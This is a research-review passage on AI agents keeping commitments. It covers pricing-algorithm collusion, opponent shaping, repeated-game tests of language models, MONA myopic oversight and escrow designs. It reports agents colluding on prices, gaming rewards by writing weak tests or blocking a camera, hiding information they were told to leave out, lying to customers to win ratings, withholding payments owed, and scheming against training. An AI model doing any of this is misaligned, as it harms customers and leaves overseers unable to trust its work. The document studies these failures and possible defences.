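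The sellers missed profitable price cuts because each one updated its estimate only for the price it had just charged. If both charge 8.34, they split the market and earn 3.17 each. Either could earn 4 by cutting its price to 6. But if a seller last tried 6 when its rival was also charging 6, it earned only 2, so its estimate for that price is low and it has no reason to try it again. When Asker and colleagues let the sellers calculate what every other price would have earned, all 100 runs settled at 2.13.

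*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, again with programs that have no memory of earlier rounds. While two programs cooperate, both expect a high payoff from it. Then one tries defecting, earns more and keeps defecting, and the other soon follows. Both now earn little, so their estimates of the payoff from defecting fall. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates of its payoff still mostly reflect the time when both cooperated. Both therefore return to cooperating, until one tries defecting again. The cycle disappears if the programs update all their estimates at the same speed.

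In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) proved that sellers without memory eventually stop cooperating and reach the competitive outcome if they explore enough. The proof covers a family of games that includes price competition. In their simulations, however, the time this took grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor δ rose. A higher δ can therefore keep prices up for longer by slowing learning, without giving either seller a reason to keep a promise.

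### Do the sellers really deter each other?

The punishments were the best evidence that Calvano and colleagues' sellers had learned to enforce an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this by training 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then switching off their learning. A forced price cut had the same effect as in the original experiment. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, which a seller enforcing high prices would have little reason to punish. In 914 pairs, the sellers returned to the same prices or cycle of prices from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

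Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way for each seller to cheat. Cutting the price for one round and then returning to normal was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that planned its prices over many rounds could raise its profit by an average of 17.5 per cent. The sellers had stopped exploring before they found such a plan. In five pairs that trained until their strategies settled, as in the original experiment, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

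These gains assume a rival that never changes its strategy, and one that kept learning might soon respond to the cheating. Calvano and colleagues also found that after a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them, which makes sense as a punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back.

The sellers cooperated much less with new partners, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a trustworthy agent. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they averaged 0.67 with the partners they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with sellers from other training runs, the average fell to 0.13. In another test, each seller faced a program that kept its price high until the seller undercut it, then punished the seller permanently. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the sellers had undercut it,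 even though they had all trained at δ = 0.95, at which keeping prices high was well worthwhile. Training with a long horizon had given them a routine that worked with one partner rather than a general tendency to keep agreements.

Other learning methods may give different results. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers do learn strict punishment, where one price cut permanently ends cooperation. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern algorithm based on neural networks, which applies what it learns about one price to similar prices. It maximised average profit, so a distant round counted as much as the next one. It could settle on high prices within 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If prices change every hour, 50,000 rounds take about six years and a million take more than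 a century.

Yet even with no discounting, punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36 per cent of the cases Frick tested. In the others, the price cut typically gained only hundredths of a per cent, so the sellers had little to learn from. A long horizon makes a self-enforcing agreement possible, but it doesn't ensure that agents will learn one.

It is also unclear how often real sellers use anything similar. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites research in which 27 per cent of repricing software providers say their algorithms are self-learning.

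### Training an agent to expect its partner to learn

A Q-learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner may also be learning. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to consider how its behavior will change what the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known early method.

Suppose the agent in the prepaid service does good work half the time, the buyer pays half the time, and both are adjusting these rates. Each purchase earns the agent 7 on average, so its expected profit is 3.50. If it raises its rate of good work by one percentage point, its expected profit falls to 3.47, so an ordinary learner does good work less often.

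A LOLA learner calculates its profit after the buyer's next adjustment. The buyer is losing 3 on an average purchase and, with a learning rate of 0.1, will cut its payment rate from 50 to 20 per cent, which would reduce the agent's expected profit to 1.40. If the agent did good work one percentage point more often, the buyer would lose only 2.86 and cut its rate to 21.4 per cent. The agent would then expect a profit of about 1.49, so it does more good work.

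Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine the two agents' behaviour. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to improve its result against θ₂, while a LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to improve its result against θ₂ + Δθ₂, where Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted learning step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner's adjustment takes into account how its own behaviour would influence the partner.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat with high probability in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although each pursued only its own reward.

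LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA is also short-sighted, since it considers only the partner's next learning step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that a later method, M-FOS, treats the whole course of the partner's learning as one long game, and applies this approach to language-model agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) aims for cooperation between agents that infer what kind of partner they have.

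An agent that can shape its partner's behavior won't necessarily treat the partner well. Once the buyer in the example is paying reliably, the agent can drop to doing five good jobs in seven, just enough to keep the buyer paying.

### Telling a language model how long the game will last

A company that deploys a language model can tell it how long a relationship is likely to last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in tournaments of repeated games, where the chance of a game ending after each round was first 10 per cent, then 25 per cent, then 75 per cent. Google's and OpenAI's models reacted to the increases in opposite ways.

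When the chance of the game ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Google's Gemini became less forgiving. After it had cooperated and its partner had defected, it cooperated again 1.7 per cent of the time, down from 3.4 per cent. After it had defected and its partner had cooperated, it returned to cooperation 12.8 per cent of the time, down from 20.2 per cent. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10 and 25 per cent, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

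Gemini's behaviour changed in the right direction, but three probabilities are too few to show whether it switched at the right one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates that threshold for a seller who earns 3 from an honest sale and 4 from a dishonest one, after which the buyer never returns. Honesty earns the seller at least as much as cheating if the chance of another sale is at least 25 per cent. A model that followed the theory would be honest at 30 per cent and cheat at 20. In the CoopEval benchmark, however, the effect of repeating a game was insensitive to δ. Models may respond to being told that a relationship will continue, without calculating how much its continuation is worth.

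Hiding the end date also seems to matter. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which they could see the current round number but not the total. Their cooperation rate stayed between 89 and 95 per cent to the end, whereas people who know which round is last tend to stop cooperating shortly before it. Customers in ContractSim knew when their last payment was due, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld it. Both results fit the theory, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the end date made the difference.

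### Favours that depend on memory

A relationship also depends on memory. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory in a setting where cooperation wasn't the task. Five coding agents each had to reconstruct a program under a deadline, and they shared one machine that only one of them could use at a time. Before each turn, they bid credits for places in the queue, sent private messages if they wished, and voted on the order. They were told to decide mainly by price.

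Some agents nevertheless traded favours. An agent might let another go first in return for a better place later, or the two might agree to alternate. The table shows the share of negotiation rounds in one task where this happened.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 without memory | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning or trading favours | 19% | 13% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
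| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Staying loyal to a coalition | 11% | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 30% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, showed this behaviour only when it could remember earlier rounds. This is partly unavoidable, since an agent can't repay a favour it has forgotten. It is more informative that GLM-5.3 formed no coalitions without memory, because an agent with no memory could still propose a deal for the future. Memory alone wasn't enough, since GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, showed none of these behaviours even when it did more reasoning.

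The comparison with and without memory covers a single model, and two of its four differences are only 6 percentage points. The percentages come from language models that classified what the agents wrote, so they measure how often agents talked about favours and reputations, not how often they kept their promises. But Kumar and colleagues found agents giving up an immediate advantage to honour an earlier deal. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" to explain its choice.

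These relationships did not always last. Later in a run, the agents traded fewer favours and bid more aggressively. GLM-5.3's median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of the run to 625 in the last, and Kimi K3's rose from 300 to 875. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their design contributed, because the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed it. Almost no strategy could have done so, since the tasks were too hard for the time allowed. Agents that judge their relationships by a goal they cannot reach may abandon ones that were helping.

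### What else a patient agent can do

Patience can also help agents keep agreements that harm buyers, such as price fixing. Suppose two agents sell the service from the earlier example to two buyers a month, and the buyers can check the work before paying, so only the price is in question. The agents agree to charge 10 and take one buyer each, which earns each agent 4. An agent that charges slightly less wins both buyers and earns almost 8 that month, but competition then drives the price down to cost. The agreement holds if δ is at least 0.5. Honest work for a prepaid buyer required 0.6, so an agent patient enough to do that work honestly could also keep a price-fixing deal with a rival.

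High prices can help buyers by giving an agent more to lose. If competition cut the price of the prepaid service to 7, honest work would earn only 1 a month, and the agent would need a δ of about 0.86 to resist skimping. But a cartel gives buyers no assurance of better work for the higher price.

A patient agent can also profit from making its customers dependent. Suppose it spends 3 to move a buyer's records into a format that no other supplier can read, and can then charge the buyer 1 more every month. This is profitable if δ is at least 0.75. An agent that ignored the future would never do it. Claude Fable 5's plan to become a competitor's wholesaler and then dictate its prices was a similar investment.

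Some AI safety researchers want short horizons to guard against scheming, a more serious danger. In Carlsmith's account, a scheming model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. To have that motive, it must care about what happens after the training episode, so a model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to build up trust for a later betrayal. This is part of the appeal of training methods such as MONA.

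A short horizon has drawbacks too, since it gives the agent less reason to finish a prepaid job. It also doesn't reliably prevent high prices, as the sellers in Asker and colleagues' study showed.

A longer horizon therefore affects whether an agent can sustain a relationship, but not whether the relationship does any good. In SCARCE, an agent that gives up its place in the queue to repay a favour keeps its word, but its owner, who never agreed to the favour, has to wait longer. Depending on the model, up to 6 per cent of rounds involved coalitions that shut out other agents with similar needs. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' arrangements made the group as a whole better or worse off.

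Repeatedly changing the partners can break up a cartel of algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that this destroyed most of the coordination between sellers that had stopped learning. Calvano and colleagues found that sellers that kept learning partly recovered it, but only after tens of thousands of rounds. Changing partners would also damage a good relationship between a supplier and a customer, who need time to learn what to expect of each other. An owner could avoid some of that damage by regularly replacing the agent that sets prices while keeping the one that looks after customers.

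## Which objectives would make a short-horizon agent keep its word?

An owner who cannot or will not give an agent a long horizon can still change its short-term objective. The owner could reward the agent for leaving relationships intact, have an overseer judge each step, make the agent care about the other side's welfare, or forbid it to break promises. In the prepaid service, each of these has to outweigh the extra 6 that the agent gets by skimping, but they lead to very different conduct when circumstances change.

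### A credit for keeping the relationship

Suppose the owner scores the agent on this month's profit, plus a credit if the relationship is intact at the end of the month. The agent does good work as long as the credit is at least 6. The relationship is worth 36 to an owner with δ = 0.9, so even an estimate of one-sixth that value would be enough.

With a perfectly accurate credit, the agent would behave exactly as a patient one does. *MONA* describes ordinary reinforcement learning as maximising the reward from the next action plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, and the credit supplies that expected value by hand. The agent would therefore also have the patient agent's faults. Most long-standing customers of British insurers renewed despite paying more, so an accurate credit would hardly fall when the agent overcharged one of them. For a tourist who will never return or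 write a review, the credit would be zero.

If the credit for keeping a buyer exceeds what the buyer is worth, the agent will be too generous. With a credit of 100, it will give away up to 100 to keep a buyer worth 36.

Errors do more harm when the agent can influence the estimate. Suppose the credit is 36 times the predicted chance that the buyer will return. The prediction should be 100 per cent after good work and zero after bad work, but a friendly closing message pushes it to 90 per cent after bad work. Skimping then scores 10 + 32.4 = 42.4, against 4 + 36 = 40 for good work. The agent stays honest only if bad work lowers the credit by at least 6, and here the reduction is 3.6. Raising the full credit to 60 would solve the problem only until the agent found a message that pushed the prediction to 95 per cent.

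Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* that training can teach this sort of trick. They trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, before finding out whether the product suited them. As training went on, the ratings rose while the real value of the purchases fell, until the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three models on offer had 8K resolution, when none did. A business that predicts loyalty from such ratings would reward its agent for the same lies.

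### An overseer for each step

*MONA*, which came from Google DeepMind, replaces the credit with the judgement of an overseer, who may be a person or another model. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. During training, the agent takes a step, the overseer judges it without seeing what happens next, and the training procedure uses only those two numbers to adjust how the agent takes that step. If the fifth step earns a fortune, the first step gets no credit for it.

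This removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards, including by preparing a trick in advance. The agent still has an incentive to influence its current reward and the overseer's approval.

In the prepaid service, the overseer must rate good work at least 6 higher than skimping. The credit has the same condition, but an overseer can approve of honest work for reasons other than profit, so its approval could protect the tourist as well. The overseer must also know about the promise. If it sees only this week's choice between a new buyer and an old order, and not what the agent told the old buyer last week, it may well approve of choosing the new buyer.

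An agent can skimp on a single job without an elaborate plan. *MONA* does not prevent this if the overseer fails to notice, and an agent that skimps but reports a job well done could win approval at once. *MONA* protects better against schemes that take several steps, such as moving a buyer's records into a format that no other supplier can read and then raising the price. An agent with no stake in the later price would have no reason to take the first step unless the overseer approved of it.

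The experiments tested these longer schemes. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When the researchers kept the same rewards but stopped the second from influencing how the model learned to write tests, it scored lower in training and wrote better code. In a loan-review task, ordinary training taught a model to disguise and pass on information it was supposed to leave out, but myopic training did not.

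The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the success rates for ordinary training and for training with a perfect overseer from the original researchers' released data. It then replaced that overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended result or to cheating.

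| Training | Agent cheats | Agent does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Myopic, with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Myopic, with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer didn't cheat, but it usually didn't do the task either. This is weak evidence about learned overseers, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes its poor performance to too little optimisation. The original researchers also added random errors to a perfect overseer's approval. The agent then needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors they found a horizon at which it did the task without cheating.

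Approval stops working as a safeguard when it depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the overseer let a frozen copy of the agent finish the job and approved of the first step if the result scored well. The agent soon learned to steer the copy, and the cheating returned. *MONA* also warns about overseers who rely on a prediction market, because traders may correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the agent will get it by cheating. A company that used a customer-retention model to approve its agent's decisions would run the same risk. If the model correctly predicted that loyal customers would pay more and stay, it would approve overcharging them.

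An agent trained this way also can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, such as the move that baffled top players when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Partly for that reason, the method's designers don't recommend it for today's systems. That limitation seems minor for an agent that handles refunds, because its owner seldom needs a strategy that nobody can explain.

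### Waiting for the consequences

Liang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and show evaluators the consequences before they rate the assistant. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the television arriving without 8K resolution. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer about the product, so the assistant can't improve a bad outcome by describing the product well.

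A study with 200 people tested the result. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome. Real utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that did.

| Result for the people who used it | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
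|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked customers for a rating at the end of the chat could have missed the problem, because it would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants (first row).

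For the buyer of a prepaid service, the main advantage of hindsight is that the evaluator can judge the service from the buyer's point of view. A cheated customer who has to come back anyway still gives a low rating, whereas a credit based on future sales would hardly change. The simulation still has to run long enough to reveal the fault. If it stops a week after a supposed data backup, the customer never discovers that the backup is missing.

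*MONA* responds that hindsight brings back the danger the overseer was there to prevent. An agent rewarded for outcomes can learn to arrange them over several steps, in ways that an evaluator will like without understanding. *MONA* prefers to use foresight and to deal with flattery and other one-step tricks by improving the overseer. The two methods guard against different kinds of cheating, so the choice depends on the work. Hindsight suits a repair that an inspector can test next month without interference from the agent, but it is riskier when the agent also writes the inspection report.

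### Caring about the other side's welfare

An agent could also keep its word because it counts what the buyer would lose. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study agents that maximise

u + λW,

where u is the agent's own payoff, W is everyone's payoff added together, including the agent's, and λ is the weight on that total. A selfish agent has λ = 0.

Good work in the prepaid service gives the agent 4 and the buyer 4, so W is 8. Skimping gives the agent 10 and the buyer −10, so W is 0. The agent does good work if 4 + 8λ is at least 10, which means λ must be at least 0.75. At 0.75, it gives the buyer's gains 43 per cent as much weight as its owner's. The calculation doesn't use an estimate of future business, so the result is the same for a tourist as for a regular customer.

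Huang and colleagues argue that agents need such concern because contracts have gaps. Suppose a court can see that the agent did the job but not how well. Any fine or bonus must then be the same for good and bad work, and adding the same amount to payoffs of 4 and 10 leaves the temptation at 6. Their main theorem is that when contracts have such gaps, selfish agents on average produce less total welfare than they could, whatever rules a designer chooses. The loss is at least the probability of the rarest situation multiplied by the smallest loss a wrong choice can cause.

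The theorem assumes that in some situations no available rule makes the best outcome stable among selfish agents, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The more informative results show that the assumption holds in two cases. In one, a breach leaves no evidence that a court could use. In the other, the rules cap the penalty below the temptation to breach, as a maximum fine of 5 would in the prepaid service. The theorem doesn't apply if a contract can cover every contingency or if penalties for a provable breach have no limit.

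The argument also concerns a game played once, so it leaves out the repeated dealings that lead patient partners to keep promises no court can verify. It is therefore a better argument for making short-horizon agents care about others than for making all agents do so.

A companion result shows that the best outcome becomes stable once λ is high enough, provided the agents can work out which outcome is best and all have the same λ. Even then, they might not reach it, because other outcomes may also remain stable.

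Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on five language models in prisoner's dilemmas with a hidden choice of effort. Each player chose whether to cooperate and how hard to work, but a contract could cover only the choice to cooperate. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table shows how often both players cooperated with high effort, which was the best joint outcome.

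| Contract | Told to maximise own payoff | Neither instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Agreed in words, not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Enforcement made selfish agents cooperate much more, at a rate of 82 per cent, but they often put in less effort on whatever the contract couldn't cover. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the difference that remained under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points and not statistically significant. Both findings fit the argument about gaps in contracts.

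In the second test, five agents fished for up to 12 simulated months from a lake with 100 tons of fish. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double and refill the lake, so the group can catch 600 tons in total. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones increased the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fish last about four months longer. Enforced contracts didn't increase the catch, partly because the agents set their limits too low. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each agent only 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered.

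These results show what happens if agents have the group's welfare as their goal. They don't show how to give agents that goal, because the researchers wrote it into the prompt, where the next owner could delete it. The researchers also estimated each model's λ from its play in simple games with no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. Four of the five models had a λ of about zero. The highest of those four estimates was 0.11, for GPT-5.4, well below the 0.75 that the prepaid job requires. The fifth model, the older GPT-4o, had a λ of at least 4.1.

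### Who takes advantage of a generous agent?

An agent with a λ of 0.75 would also be willing to do the job for a buyer who refuses to pay. Working for nothing costs it 6 and gives the buyer 14, so u + λW is −6 + 0.75 × 8, or zero, the same as turning the buyer away. With a slightly higher λ, it would work free for anyone who asked. The agent already has the payment when it decides whether to do a prepaid job, so the calculation is the same as for an unpaid one. Customers could exploit this agent much as they exploited Claudius, the shopkeeper that gave away its stock, though Claudius had no such formula.

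Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and that it gains more than the others if it alone exploits them. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code and refuse to deal with any that lacked concern for others. That might work if both owners are willing to publish their agents' code. A company that treats its agent's prompt as a trade secret would need another way to prove that the agent has this concern.

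Another problem is that this objective gives the agent no reason to keep a promise to pay. A refund of 10 takes 10 from the agent and gives 10 to the buyer, so W stays the same and u falls. However high λ is, the agent does better to refuse. For the same reason, an agent with this objective would withhold the last payment for food it had already received, as GPT-5.6 Sol usually did in the catering contracts. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by studying only dilemmas in which cooperation raises the total. Many commercial promises are about who gets the money after both sides have created the value, and concern for the total doesn't help with those.

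Concern for the total helps an agent decide when a job is no longer worth doing. If the cost of the prepaid job rose to 20, even an agent with a very high λ would rightly stop, but it would also keep the buyer's 10.

### Promises as limits on what the agent may do

A credit, an approval score or a weight on welfare gives the agent a reason to keep a promise, but a big enough gain from breaking it can outweigh that reason. A credit of 36 deters the agent from cheating when it would gain 6, but not when it would gain 60. The objective can instead treat the promise as a constraint, so that the agent looks for the most profitable plan among those that keep it.

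In Sajja and Zimmermann's catering experiment, a program called the rational complier rules out any plan that is too likely to break the contract, then picks the most profitable of the rest. The conditional complier also stops complying once the other side breaks the contract, which is an advantage over the agent that works free for everyone. It pays what it owes because it bases the decision on what the contract requires, not on whether the payment increases the total.

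To do this, the program needs the promise in a form it can check, with quantities, dates and prices. A language model translated the catering contracts accurately, but the negotiators had been required to state the main terms explicitly. An understanding to treat the florist fairly after a frost would be harder to translate.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a similar limit for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares a straightforward maximiser, who takes the best available option at every moment, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps fair agreements with others disposed to do the same. The constrained maximiser passes up some gains but gets offers that the straightforward maximiser never receives. Gauthier assumes only that people can judge each other's dispositions better than chance.

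In the prepaid service, suppose one-time buyers recognise and pay an honest agent with probability p, and mistakenly pay a cheat with probability q. Honesty earns 4p on average and cheating earns 10q, so an honest disposition is more profitable if p is more than 2.5 times q. If buyers pay 90 per cent of honest agents, for example, honesty is more profitable only if they pay fewer than 36 per cent of cheats. This would work even at δ = 0 because it doesn't depend on future business, but only if buyers can tell the two kinds of agent apart before they pay.

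### Why not break the promise once the buyer has paid?

Once the buyer has paid, the honest disposition no longer benefits the agent, and skimping still earns it 6 more than good work. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. On this view, Gauthier has shown why an agent should want to be honest, or to seem honest, but not why it should do good work after it has been paid.

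Edward McClennen distinguishes three kinds of chooser in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A myopic chooser takes whatever looks best at each moment and may abandon a plan halfway. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and rejects any plan it would later abandon. A resolute chooser follows a plan because it adopted that plan. If buyers can tell which kind they are dealing with, the first two get no orders and earn 0, while the resolute chooser earns 4. McClennen argues that a way of choosing has a weak claim to be the rational one if it predictably leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.

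In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out its plan as long as it expects to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. Good work leaves the prepaid agent with 4, compared with 0 if it had never made the deal, so it should do the work. If the cost of the work rises to 12, keeping the promise would leave the agent with −2, so the test no longer requires it to, even though the work is worth 14 to the buyer. A buyer who wanted protection against rising costs would need an agent that follows a stricter rule.

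Michael Bratman objected that once the buyer has paid, the agent can no longer choose not to have made the deal, and that a rational agent compares only the choices it still has. McClennen and Gauthier would reply that an agent loses the order because it judges each moment separately.

A designer who can train an AI agent to keep its promises doesn't have to settle whether the final act is rational. But the agent could reason its way to the same objection. The Claude Opus 5 caterer that stopped cooking had worked out that the remaining payments were worth less than the ingredients, which is a practical case of Parfit's point. Training would have to produce an agent that can make this calculation and still deliver the food.

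### Has training produced agents that keep their word?

Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that it is still unclear how to train language models to contract in this way. In their experiment, a sentence in the prompt prevented most breaches, but an owner can leave it out.

The middle column of the prisoner's dilemma results gives the best evidence that current training produces some respect for agreements. When the models had neither a selfish nor a prosocial instruction, an unenforced agreement raised the share of best outcomes from 9 to 89 per cent. The models usually worked hard even though the agreement couldn't mention effort. Part of the increase may come from the prompt's wording, since a sample prompt that Huang and colleagues published told the models to "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms". Both players also chose at the same time, so neither had to decide whether to keep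 the agreement after the other already had.

This respect mostly disappeared when the researchers told the models to maximise their own payoff. With the same kind of unenforced agreement, four of the five models then never reached the best outcome. GPT-5.4 Mini reached it in 52 per cent of games, even though its estimated λ was zero. One would expect this combination from an agent that cares little for others' payoffs but is reluctant to break an agreement, so concern for others and promise-keeping may need separate training.

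Whether an agent expects enforcement also matters. In a smaller test of Grok 4.1 Fast, Huang and colleagues kept the agreement fixed and changed only whether they told the model that someone would enforce it. In simple games without hidden effort, the model broke the agreement 4 per cent of the time when it expected enforcement and 27 per cent when it didn't. In the fishing game, the figures were 51 and 85 per cent. Without enforcement, then, it usually kept its word in the simple games but seldom did when fishing for its own gain. An agent that treated promise-keeping as a firm limit would have behaved the same in all four conditions.

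Results from simulated vending machines are similar for newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest after Anthropic dropped some of its business training, which suggests that training can change this behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to collude but was less scrupulous about suppliers and refunds, so it seems to have learned to avoid particular kinds of misconduct rather than to keep its word in general. GPT-6 Astra is the most encouraging case because it was honest and had the highest average balance. But keeping a promise takes more than honesty about prices and refunds, and the simulation rarely tests whether an agent will do costly work for someone who has already paid.

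None of these studies compared two copies of a model that differed only in whether training had rewarded them for keeping promises. A direct test would tell two such copies to maximise profit in a catering contract and compare what each does once the customer has paid. It would also need contracts unlike those in training, to show whether promise-keeping carries over.

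## Which contracts and institutions work without a far-sighted agent?

An agent that ignores next month's profit still responds to money it can lose before its score becomes final, so an agent with δ = 0 did the prepaid job when the buyer held back 7 until inspection. That arrangement needed a buyer patient enough to pay the 7 after inspection, a requirement that escrow removes.

Suppose the buyer deposits the price of 10 with an escrow holder, a third party. The escrow holder pays the agent part of it immediately and keeps the rest, h, until an inspector approves the work. Good work still earns the agent 4, and skimping earns it 10 − h, so the agent does at least as well by being honest if h is at least 6, even at δ = 0. The buyer can't withhold the rest after good work, because the escrow holder has the money.

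The agent's score must count the held-back money only when the escrow holder releases it, or the agent would lose nothing by skimping.

### When the inspector misses bad work

If the inspector catches bad work with probability q, skimping earns the agent 10 − qh on average, so h must be at least 6/q.

| Chance of catching bad work | Least the agent must stand to lose | How to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
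| 100% | 6 | Hold back 6 |
| 75% | 8 | Hold back 8 |
| 60% | 10 | Hold back the whole price |
| 50% | 12 | Hold back the whole price and add a bond of 2 |
| 10% | 60 | Hold back the whole price and add a bond of 50 |

A bond is money that the agent's owner puts up and forfeits if the inspector finds bad work. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that building contractors already provide performance bonds, and proposes a combination of escrow, collateral and insurance for AI agents. Insurance that pays the buyer deters the agent only if the insurer recovers the money from the agent's owner.

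Bonds become impractical when inspection is weak. In the last row, the owner has to post a bond of 50 for a job that earns 4, and an honest small business may not be able to afford that.

Inspectors can also reject good work. If they wrongly reject a share f of good jobs, the condition becomes (q − f)h ≥ 6. With q at 75 per cent and f at 15 per cent, the holdback has to rise from 8 to the full 10, and the honest agent's average profit falls from 4 to 2.5. A buyer who acts as the inspector has a reason to reject good work, since each rejection gets the buyer a free service.

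Dividing the job into stages reduces how much the buyer must deposit at once. If each of six stages costs the agent 1, the buyer can deposit 1.67 at a time, and the agent gains 0.67 by completing each stage. This works only if the inspector can judge each stage separately. In one of the catering contracts described earlier, the customer had paid $173 of the $180 by week 7, with two deliveries still to come. If an escrow holder had instead released $36 after each of the five deliveries, the caterer would have gained from every delivery whose ingredients cost less than $36.

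*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests two slower safeguards for expensive deals. The agent's owner approves the deal before the agent commits to it, and the contract names an arbitrator and a period in which either side can cancel. Both safeguards work at human speed, so they suit a single large order, such as a year's supply of roses, better than thousands of small purchases.

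### Who checks the checker?

For some jobs, an agent can prove that it has done the work. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes an agent that hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program verifies the proof and pays.

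A program can't taste a pizza or tell whether a customer got good advice. In ACP, an existing payment system for agents, another agent evaluates the work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the client's money goes into a shared escrow account, which later pays the provider, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that using an evaluator replaces trust in the provider with trust in the evaluator.

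In the prepaid service, the agent would pay up to 6 for a false approval. Suppose the evaluator earns 0.50 a job on 100 jobs a month, and would lose all of that business if anyone discovered a bribe. It would refuse a single bribe of 6 if its own δ were at least 0.11. If it could take bribes on all 100 jobs before anyone noticed, its δ would have to be at least 0.92. **Escrow therefore doesn't remove the need for someone who cares about the future, but one patient evaluator can serve many impatient agents.**

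### Mediators and side payments

Two other arrangements change the game itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

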